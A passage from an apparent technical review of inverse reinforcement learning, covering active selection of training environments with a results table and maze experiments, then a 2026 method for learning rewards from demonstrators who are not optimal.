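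After this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. This extends the fast error rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for a single environment. In an environment outside the set, extra error can remain if behaviour there depends on weights that none of the available environments reveal.

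In one experiment, methods learned from 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states. The table gives their worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. For the last column, some training environments differed from each other much more than others did.

| Method | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
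| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With only one training environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy. This weakens the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, at least when the reward can be any function of states and actions. With the evenly diverse training set, using several environments made a much larger difference than choosing them actively. The choice mattered more with the unevenly diverse set, where taking every environment in turn cut the loss only from 24.36 to 19.59, while active choice without a warm-up cut it to 12.63.

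Choosing the maze for each demonstration helped most in a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, 20 demonstrations in mazes the algorithm chose worked as well as 100 in mazes taken in turn. The algorithm often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The soft-optimal expert wandered at random there, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made results slightly worse. All the tests used environments small enough for the algorithm to compute optimal policies, and the theory assumes that we know how random the expert is.

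### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People who give demonstrations are rarely even approximately optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that each demonstrator $k$ comes with a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much return they lose. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator loses more than their limit under it. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can only shrink.

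A new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set if they visit enough new state-action pairs and their limit is low enough. For example, suppose rewards add up to 1 over all pairs, earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs, and the new one spends 10% of the time on others. Then a limit below $0.1/50=0.002$ is enough. With enough coverage, the set can converge to the rewards under which the optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

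Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy baseline, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The baseline rewards whatever demonstrators do often, and at any given shortcut on this grid, most of them took the longer route.

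A constant reward would score zero on this measure, the best possible result, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy. They also ran a test in which a constant reward would score 50%. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned to score their answers. The model scored fully correct answers higher than nearly correct ones 75% of the time, while the maximum entropy baseline averaged 32%.

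The method depends on limits that someone has to supply. If a limit is too low, it can exclude the true reward, and if it is too high, the demonstrator adds little information. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high ones and lowering them while checking performance on validation data.
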